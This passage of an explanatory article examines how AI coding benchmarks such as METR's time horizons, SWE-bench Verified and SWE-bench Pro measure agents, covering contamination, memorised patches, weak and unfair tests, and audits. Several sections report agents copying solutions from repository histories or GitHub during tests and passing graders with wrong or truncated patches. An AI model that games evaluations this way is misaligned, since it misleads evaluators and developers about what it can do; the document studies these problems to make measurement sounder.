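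Errors that grow with the length of the task matter more, because they change the slope. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but half as long as they should be for the longest. The rise from GPT-2 to o3 would then be 12.7 doublings instead of 11.7, which shortens the doubling time by only 8%. In an outside check, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and also found little effect on the doubling time, which always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves changed much more.

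The same error would matter far more over a single year. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. At that pace the horizon doubles fewer than three times in a year, so a twofold error in the human times for the longest tasks could create or hide much of the acceleration. Kwa mentions that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, has raised this concern, since most of the longer tasks have only estimated times.

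### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested how much it matters that their tasks are simpler than real work. They listed 16 features that make work messy, and three people marked which of these each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The features include changing environments, mistakes that can't be undone, resources that can run out (such as a limited number of guesses), and an opponent that exploits weak play. A task's *messiness score* is the number of features it has.

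Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If the curve predicts 65% success on a one-hour task of ordinary messiness, an agent might succeed only about 41% of the time on a one-hour task that scores three points higher. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function when every test of a guess counted against it.

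Judging from the transcripts, one reason is that the agents often assumed they knew how to do a task and looked for information only after something went wrong. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to communicate with a program. Even agents that succeeded usually guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error.

Agents nevertheless improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. If the time horizon on messy tasks is shorter by a constant factor, it still doubles at the same rate. A horizon ten times shorter would put performance on messy tasks about two years behind.

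It is uncertain how far this extends, because none of the tasks is very messy. Their average messiness score is 3.2 out of 16 and the highest is 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They also chose messiness features that they expected to trouble the models of the time. This choice may exaggerate the effect of messiness on success rates and make that effect a poor guide to later models.

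*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as the central weakness of the measure. Every task has a precise, automatic test of success, and developers can train a model on anything that has such a test, so benchmarks may consist of the work at which AI is unusually good. In the comments, one reader answered that messiness affects how well agents do at a given moment but not the trend, which METR had observed rather than derived from a theory. Another replied that people want to know when AI will be able to do particular things, such as make scientific discoveries, and that this requires knowing the current level of performance as well as the trend. The messiness analysis supports the first reader within the range that METR tested, but it can't settle the matter for much messier work.

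### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. METR has had to correct several misreadings of the measure, the most common being that an agent with this horizon can work by itself for two hours. Agents are usually faster than people, which METR attributes partly to their taking fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go. But an agent may also run all night on a task that a person could do in twenty minutes.

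A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across those tasks. It doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance at each one, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore helps with some failures but not others.

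A user also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Half of the attempts fail on tasks at the horizon, and somebody has to find out which ones. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The horizon can also be far shorter in fields that the tasks don't cover. METR found it to be 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen.

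Doubling the time horizon doesn't double the work a user can automate. An agent with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but each intervention takes longer because the user has to read more unfamiliar code and fix more complicated mistakes. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and fixing code by hand.

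The 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement of reliability. The curve has only two adjustable numbers. Suppose the agent in the worked example improves at eight-hour tasks and stays the same at short ones. The best fit might now have a 50% horizon of 150 minutes and a flatter slope of 0.45. The 80% horizon would then fall from 24 minutes to about 18, though the agent hasn't become worse at anything.

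At still higher success rates, the formula gives numbers that mean very little. For the original agent, it gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. Kwa estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of human time, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

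### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

During 2025, the horizons of the leading models rose from about one hour to more than four. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from that December, pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks take humans between one and four hours, so solving one or two more of them can raise a model's horizon a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because failing all six tasks of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggested that Anthropic might have avoided training the model for these out of caution.

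Most of the tasks are private, but their topics are public. Many of those in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which AI companies have other reasons to train for. A company could therefore raise its models' time horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that developers have probably aimed a lot of extra training data at software benchmarks, so progress may be slower in fields where such data are harder to produce.

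The critic also suspected that the exponential trend was built into the method. Suppose ten tasks take people 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes. An agent that can do only the five shortest has a horizon between 16 and 32 minutes. Each further task it can do adds 10 percentage points to its success rate and doubles its horizon. A steady rise in the success rate therefore produces exponential growth in the horizon, which can be calculated almost entirely from the success rate.

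METR's researchers accept part of this. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks ranked high on their own list of reasons why people read too much into the horizon. The problem has grown as agents have improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's update from November 2026, describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

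The choice of a logistic curve made little difference. A METR employee replaced it with a different curve and still found exponential growth. Another reader assumed no overall curve and estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length, which gave somewhat wider intervals and a similar trend. The long-run trend doesn't depend on the 14 tasks, since it covers six years and tasks from one second to thirty hours.

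With the ten imaginary tasks, each newly solved task doubles the horizon, but the method doesn't guarantee that agents will learn new tasks at regular intervals. If models had stopped improving in 2024, the horizon would have stopped growing too. The arithmetic does show that the exponential shape depends on measuring progress in human time, but it leaves open whether an agent with twice the horizon is twice as capable in any other sense, which several readers doubted.

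Human time is also a weaker guide to difficulty among the longer tasks. It accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rates across all the tasks, but this fell to 51% when a reader left out the short SWAA questions. A METR researcher replied that the figure always falls when the tasks cover a narrower range, and that METR had added the short questions to widen the range. That is true, but the time horizons of the leading 2025 agents were all within the narrower range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) later found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for agents.

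Six years of data and a different curve make it less likely that the trend is due to chance, but none of the replies removes the concern about training. If companies train their models on tasks like METR's, the horizon can rise steadily on those tasks and more slowly elsewhere. Kwa concedes that developers can train on anything a program can grade. To avoid overestimating how agents do in practice, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones companies build for training, and Kwa says this is hard.

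## 2025–2026: Memorised answers, shortcuts and the suites built against them

Contamination, where a model trains on the test tasks themselves, is a more serious problem than training on tasks similar to METR's, which may still teach the model something useful. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to contamination because its issues and gold patches were on GitHub for years before the benchmark existed.

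### How public tasks reach a model

Developers train language models on large collections of text and code from the internet. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) notes that the training data for Codex, Meta's LLaMA and Google's PaLM included GitHub repositories. Such data can contain the fix for a benchmark task in several forms. The project's current version contains the repaired code, the pull request shows the change line by line, and the release notes describe it. People have also posted copies of the benchmark. Filtering out those copies does not remove the other three sources.

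Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's tasks, because most developers keep their training data secret. StarCoder, an open code model, is an exception. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports that researchers searched StarCoder's training data and found 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

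A model may memorise the gold patch itself from such data. It may learn the repository well enough to go straight to the right file when given a complaint about Django's login page, as an experienced Django developer would. It may also learn from a later release what the maintainers eventually decided to do.

Recalling the solution defeats the purpose of the test. Familiarity with Django is a real skill, but it helps little with a company's private code. Knowing a later release helps most when the hidden tests require something the issue doesn't mention.

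### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the name of a repository and the text of an issue. The models had to name a file that the gold patch changes. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Source of the issues | Correct file named by o3 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same repositories | 59% |
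| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% |

Some issues mention the file. Without those, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects.

o3 could name the right file in over half of the issues from projects outside SWE-bench, so much of its 76% on Verified is unremarkable. Why it scored 17 points higher on Verified than on newer issues from the same repositories is harder to explain. Memory of the particular tasks would account for the gap, though Verified's issues are also clearer because reviewers selected them for clarity. Liang and colleagues put more emphasis on familiarity with SWE-bench's repositories, but in their chart o3 scored only 4 points lower on the outside projects than on the newer issues. The age of the tasks therefore seems to matter more than their source.

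They also removed whole functions from files and asked models to recreate them from the issue and the rest of the file. Claude 4 Opus's versions shared 35% of their five-token sequences with the gold version on Verified, but only 18% on the newer issues. In another experiment, the models saw only the code that precedes each fix, with no description of the problem. Claude 4 Opus exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Many of these passages are short, so some matches may be lucky guesses.

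Prathifkumar and colleagues asked models to name every file that needed changing, again from the issue alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found them all in 65% and 63% of the Verified tasks, but in only 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs, and 8 to 19% of recent tasks from SWE-rebench. The size of this gap depends on the requirement to name every file. When one correct file was enough, the models scored 71 to 73% on Verified and 30 to 45% elsewhere, about a twofold difference. Fixes in the other collections may simply involve more files.

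### GPT-5 questions three models

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code it was working on might be older. OpenAI attributes this information to Django's release notes. GPT-5.2 could have used information about Django's development to anticipate the tests, even if it had never seen the task or its patch.

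For its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. For each task, GPT-5 had the identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to try different approaches. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the reply contained that GPT-5 hadn't supplied. In the strongest cases, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

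All three models reproduced details of some tasks from memory. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash described the issue and wrote out the patch, including the line numbers.

The other two published examples are less clear. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a condition from Astropy's code word for word, but the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in the repository for any agent that opened the file to see. GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines that a Django fix adds, but placed them before the code that looks for a username under another label, such as an e-mail address, so its patch could have blocked valid logins.

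These examples show that the models had been exposed to SWE-bench's material, but not how much their scores are inflated. GPT-5 had the answers and could make repeated attempts, so the published cases are the most striking ones it found. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected. It mentions evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but doesn't say how large the effect is.

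### From exposure to inflated scores

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model bit by bit and noted when it produced details it hadn't been shown. Every model tested could recall part of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of the 500 tasks. Even a reliable count of remembered tasks, however, would not show how much memorisation inflates scores.

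Suppose an agent remembers 90 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and resolves 85 of those 90. If it could have resolved 80 of them without remembering anything, its score is inflated by 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point. If it could have resolved only 35, the inflation is 10 points.

A simple check for memorisation is to compare agents' successful patches with the gold patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a suite that includes tasks on restructuring code and writing tests, reports that the two were much less similar than they would be if the agents had copied. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely, but agents may still have remembered part of the answer, such as which file to change, and written their own patches.

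Chen and colleagues tried to remove the benefit of memory by disguising the repositories. They kept the bug and the tests the same but reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behaviour. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

| Model | Resolved, original | Resolved, disguised | Actions per task |
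|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks chosen for signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

For the first three models, renaming alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2 points. In the cases where the researchers broke down the extra actions, more than 80% went into exploring the repository. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

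The disguise might lower scores even without memorisation, because good names help everybody. A programmer who had never heard of Django would also find a database query harder to recognise if it were called a ledger. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model resolved 17.27% with or without the disguise. This is encouraging but weak evidence for memorisation, because the model resolved only 19 tasks, and a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five.

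### Answers left in the environment

An agent can also find the answer during the test. Its copy of the repository may still contain a later version of the code, or the agent may find the repaired version online. Agents have also passed grading without doing the task. These shortcuts don't depend on training data, so they can affect even new tasks.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the SWE-bench Pro suite after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, found similar copying in its own tests. It then removed the history from the agent's copy of each project and blocked access to GitHub, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. With these changes, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%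 in OpenAI's scaffold, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. Shortcuts therefore probably added little to OpenAI's figure, though CAIS warns that stronger models may find ways around its changes.

Tests alone can't distinguish a copied fix from an original one, so evaluators have to examine the record of the run. When there are thousands of runs, a program or language model can flag suspicious ones for people to read. SWE-rebench, which tests agents on recent issues, switches off web search in the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex. Web search can't be switched off in a third agent, Junie, so the team checked by hand that its runs hadn't relied on searches outside the project's repository.

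Evaluators must then decide how to score the runs they reject. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, and reviewers find that it copied the answer in 10 of them. If those runs count as failures, the score is 50%. If they are left out, the score is 50 out of 90, or 56%. Evaluators can also close the loophole and repeat the 10 runs, which gives a score between 50% and 60%. Repeating them is the fairest option, since the agent might have solved some of these tasks without copying, but it requires extra runs. Under any of these rules, the corrected score is too high if the reviewers missed any shortcuts.

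It isn't always clear what counts as a shortcut. Reading a library's manual online seems fair, since programmers look things up all the time, but copying the finished patch doesn't. Reading the manual for a later version, and learning from it how the maintainers solved the problem, is somewhere in between. Unless the instructions say what is allowed, two evaluators can reasonably score the same run differently.

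### Regularly refreshed issues

One defence against memorisation is to test models on issues that didn't exist when they were trained. SWE-bench-Live, led by Microsoft researchers, collects new issues automatically and gives each task its own container. Its first release in May 2025 had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, according to the SWE-bench-Live website, and a month later there were 1,565 from 164. BrightCoding's *SWE-bench-Live* reports that the suite grows by 50 Python tasks a month and also has sets for other languages and for Windows.

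*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced the suite and reported that the best agent resolved 19.25% of its tasks, at a time when leading agents resolved over 60% of Verified. Memorisation could explain the gap, but so could the earlier removal of vague and unfair tasks from Verified. A comparison within the new suite is more informative. The best agent resolved 22.96% of the new issues from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.89% of those from other repositories, although the other repositories were smaller and simpler. Agents' familiarity with SWE-bench's repositories may explain this difference of about 4 points, and using new issues doesn't remove that advantage.

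SWE-bench-Live keeps its "lite" and "verified" subsets fixed while the full set grows, so that models on the leaderboard can be compared fairly on the same tasks, but this means the subsets get older like any other fixed benchmark.

SWE-rebench compares models on tasks from a chosen period. It normally runs each model five times per task in the same scaffold, and marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. This rule is cautious because developers finish collecting training data before they release a model.

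In February 2026, its batch had 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and nine other systems scored at least 60%. The same model had scored 51.7% on the 48 tasks from January, according to AI-Radar. The 14-point difference doesn't reflect an improvement in the model, because the tasks were different and the team had also removed an 80-step limit and begun to tell agents the names of some functions that the tests call.

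Small batches make such swings likely. For a model that resolves about 65% of the tasks, the standard error from the choice of 57 tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{57}} \approx 0.063$$

or about 6 percentage points. The website's own margin for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.66 points, is far too small to include this and evidently reflects differences between runs on the same tasks. SWE-rebench has since moved to larger and less frequent batches, such as the 110 tasks from March to May 2026 described in AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*.

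New repositories can also contain old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a statistical test for signs that a model has memorised a repository, and applies it to three older models, including GPT-4o, using 580 repositories that were mostly newer than the models' training data. Depending on the model, 12 to 14% of the repositories showed such signs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The likely reason is that programmers reuse code and documentation from earlier projects.

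### Restrictive licences and private code

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, tries to keep its tasks out of training data through licensing and secrecy rather than recent dates. It has 1,865 tasks in three parts: a public set of 731 tasks, a held-out set, and a commercial set based on companies' private code. The public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. For the open-source code, Scale AI chose repositories with restrictive licences such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes software built on the code to release their own source code on the same terms. Scale AI hopes these licences will deter AI companies from training on the code. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of how well models review code, uses the same method.

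However, anyone can download GPL code as easily as Django. When OpenAI applied its February 2026 probe to SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. In April, OpenAI noted in its GPT-5.5 launch announcement that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation on the public set. According to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Anthropic also wrote that its checks had flagged some of the suite's tasks.

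OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the top score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models surely account for much of this, but nobody has measured how much is due to exposure. OpenAI stopped recommending the suite because it judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, not because of exposure.

Models are less likely to have memorised private code, but it is hard to obtain in quantity. For *Real-SWE*, Specific Labs licensed code from businesses and built tasks on topics such as billing and taxes. According to the company's *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold came first among eight combinations of model and scaffold, with 38.8%. The suite has only ten tasks, so each is worth 10 percentage points. The company ran every combination eight times on each task, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't make ten tasks representative.

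Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal suite called Expert-SWE without saying what is in it. Ganhotra argues that companies should publish an audit trail for such suites too, covering how they reviewed the tasks, any unstated requirements in the tests and how they checked for leakage. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model usually requires sending the tasks to its developer's servers.

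### Newly written tasks

When people write tasks from scratch, there is no earlier pull request for a model to have memorised. Terminal-Bench takes this approach with command-line tasks. In one, the agent has to set up a server so that a file sent to it with Git appears on a web page. Contributors wrote the instructions, tests and reference solution for each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and supplied a container for each. But the tasks and solutions are public, so the protection lasts only until developers train new models on data that include them.

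*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) releases 24 of its 100 tasks and keeps the other 76 secret. Working engineers wrote the tasks, which are change requests for 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. The typical request is 148 words, about as long as a SWE-bench issue, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 in SWE-bench.

The graders also undergo more checks than SWE-bench's did. The reference solution must score 1, and both the untouched code and a change that does nothing must score 0. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly classify other patches, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and deliberate attempts to cheat. These checks catch some shortcuts before any agent has tried the task.

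In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that may be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5%. These figures include partial credit, so they aren't resolve rates. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs.

Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so scores would probably be higher on a random selection of engineering work. A model can't have memorised a solution that an engineer has only just written and kept secret, but the projects are public, so it may have been trained on the surrounding code.

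## 2024–2026: Audits find tests that misjudge solutions

A grader that relies on tests can pass a wrong patch or fail a right one. In the library example, the hidden tests cover only Los Angeles and Honolulu, so a patch that corrects the date for those two cities alone would pass, although users in Denver would still get late reminders. If the tests called a new function by the name it has in the gold patch, a patch that corrected the date everywhere but gave the function another name would fail.

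Scores rise when tests accept wrong patches and fall when they reject correct ones. A *broken task* is one whose wording or tests make its results unreliable in either direction. Researchers have looked for wrongly accepted patches mostly among agents' successes, and for wrongly rejected ones among the tasks that agents keep failing.

### Wrong patches that pass

The earliest studies relied on reading patches by hand. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) reviewed the successes of SWE-agent with GPT-4 and cut its score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.4% to 10.0%. Only part of the drop came from wrong patches, because the team also removed tasks whose issue or discussion gave the solution away. Jarmak reports that on the full SWE-bench, 32.67% of the successes involved such leaks and 31.08% had passed weak tests.

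*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) tested three agents' passing patches with all of each project's test files, not just those the pull request had changed, and 7.8% failed. The study also had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the gold patch, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches.

But a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't always wrong. The researchers examined 77 of these patches and were certain that 28.6% were wrong. One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a crash in SymPy, where a check for imaginary coordinates raised an error on ordinary ones in a certain mode. The agent had switched the check off in that mode. The researchers estimated that weak tests had raised the three agents' scores by about 6 percentage points.

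*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison to produce tests that other researchers can add to the suite. GPT-4o follows steps much like those of Agentless to find a suitable place for new tests, then writes 61 versions. If an agent's patch and the gold patch get different results, two of the researchers check whether the original tests were too weak.

One such task comes from Seaborn, a charting library, where a function that fits a curve to data should handle missing values. The original test has missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removes them from x and y separately. If only x has a missing value, the two lists end up with different lengths and the patch raises an error.

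The new tests exposed weak tests in 26 of Verified's 500 tasks and rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found that the program for reading test results often misread them, for instance when one test's output took up two lines. Fixing both problems showed that 169 passing patches on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite were wrong. The scores changed little. The leading agent on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the runner-up.

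### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed, all from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard. This was far more than the previous attempt found.

The method has two stages. In the first, GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes additional tests. It then rewrites any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program finds which nearby lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run some of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests that do.

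A test can run a line of code without detecting that the result is wrong, so the second stage checks whether the tests catch subtle faults. GPT-5 writes *mutants*, variants of the gold patch that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether a mutant behaves differently from the gold patch. If it does and the new tests miss it, GPT-5 adds a test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails. If the mutant is a valid alternative that the tests reject, GPT-5 loosens the tests.

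For the Astropy task described earlier, one mutant accepts "NO" and "no" as markers for a missing value, but not "No". The original tests use only the first two spellings, so the mutant passes.

In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed the earlier tests failed the stronger ones. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and all 30 agents changed rank. The leader's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth.

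Some of the rejected patches were clearly wrong. In one Django task, a button that saves a copy of a record should depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them. An agent's patch required both, which hid the button from users who could add records but not change them. Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by fault and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that fixed only part of the problem.

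### Whether the added tests are fair

Some of the added tests had the opposite problem and could reject correct solutions. The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand and found unfair tests in 53. One of these tasks is about a crash in the testing tool pytest when it displays a certain kind of data. The gold patch happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and an added test failed any solution that displayed more, although the issue doesn't mention a limit.

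Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks would still give 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the passing patches. Most of the result therefore holds without the corrections, but it still relies on the researchers' judgement that the tests for the other 447 tasks were fair.

In another Django task, 25 patches failed because they couldn't handle a database password stored as a number. The gold patch converts the password to text, but the only change requested in the issue is a different way of passing the password to another program. Reviewers might disagree about whether the missing conversion is a bug or a requirement that nobody stated.

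*TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) criticises SWE-ABS for taking expected behaviour from the gold patch. In the paper's own method, an agent reads a passing patch and writes tests for requirements in the task description that the patch may violate. A test counts only if the gold patch passes it and a second agent agrees that the description requires the tested behaviour. These tests rejected 61 of 805 passing attempts on Verified (7.6%).

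This is far below the 19.8% from SWE-ABS, but TestJack's patches came from GPT-5.6 Sol, while those in the SWE-ABS study came from 30 agents from 2025. Better patches could therefore explain part of the gap. The standards also differ. When Yao and colleagues ran both methods on the same patches from three other suites, only about half of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected also failed their own audit. The share of patches passing Verified that are wrong therefore depends partly on how much a patch must get right beyond what the issue specifies.

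Jarmak argues that a corrected score of this kind is still an upper limit, because wrong patches may still pass if a task's tests didn't change or if the new tests don't cover the faulty behaviour. This is true only if the added tests are fair, because an unfair test pushes the score too low.

Tests written from scratch can also misjudge solutions. TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE, a suite whose creators wrote new tests to avoid the weaknesses of those from pull requests. One task requires compressed data to be smaller than an earlier version. An agent's code passed by cutting off the end of the data, which made it unreadable, because the test checked only the length.

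### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on the opposite error. It had run its o3 model 64 times on every task in Verified and selected the 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

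A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. In the issue, a user asks for pylint's diagram tool, which draws a program's classes, to show the type of each value. The original pull request added a function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. A patch without a function of that name therefore fails, even if its diagrams are correct.

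The example of tests that are too wide comes from SymPy. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for solutions of

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

that is, numbers $x$ whose $n$th power leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $p$. If $a$ is a multiple of $p$, then $x = 0$ is a solution, and a user reports that the function misses it. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and the hidden tests check all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the problem in the description and failed on the other two, which they had no way of knowing about.

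The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks faulty, or about 82. If they were right, at least 16.4% of Verified's 500 tasks are faulty. The 59.4% rate can't be extrapolated to the whole suite. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 often failed them, and tests that reject correct solutions are one cause of failure.

The other 362 tasks probably contain few tests that are too strict, because o3 passed them consistently. They may contain many tests that are too lenient, which this audit wasn't designed to find. SWE-ABS exposed wrong patches in 251 tasks, so at least 113 of those are among the 362.

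OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person. Later scores suggest that most of them weren't impossible. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or known it from training, and the reviewers may have been too strict about some tasks. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting Verified scores, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

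### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Five months later, OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

In one review, agents studied each flagged task in its environment, where they could run tests and check whether the surrounding code cleared up an ambiguity. After several passes, a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the suite. In the other review, five engineers judged each flagged task before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so all these figures exclude any broken tasks among them.

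OpenAI sorted the faults into four main categories. The table adds examples, the first two from the Verified audit and the last two from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). That paper presents a repaired version of the suite that Scale AI, the original developer, made with Reflection AI.

| Category | Likely error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests (called "narrow" in February) | A right patch fails | The pylint tests require a function named `get_annotation` |
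| Underspecified instructions ("wide" tests in February) | A right patch fails | The SymPy tests check three fixes, but the description mentions one |
| Low-coverage tests | A wrong patch passes | A task asks for a cache, and a cache that never stores anything passes |
| Misleading instructions | A patch that follows them fails | The instructions specify one type of input for a function, and the test supplies another |

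The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the suite, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

### Scoring 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

By then, the best model had scored 80.3% on Pro's public tasks. If no solution could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

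The model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken, which leaves 531 others, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, which leaves 482 others, so by their count it passed at least 105 broken ones.

Low-coverage tests can explain some of this, because they let incomplete patches through. The agent-assisted review flagged about 30 tasks for this fault, and the engineers flagged about 69. Even if the model passed all of these and every sound task, it must have passed another 26 to 36 tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions.

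Such tasks are unreliable but not always impossible. A model may choose the same function name as the maintainers by following the project's conventions. It may also reproduce the fix from its training data or find it online. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those tasks after they blocked access to the site.

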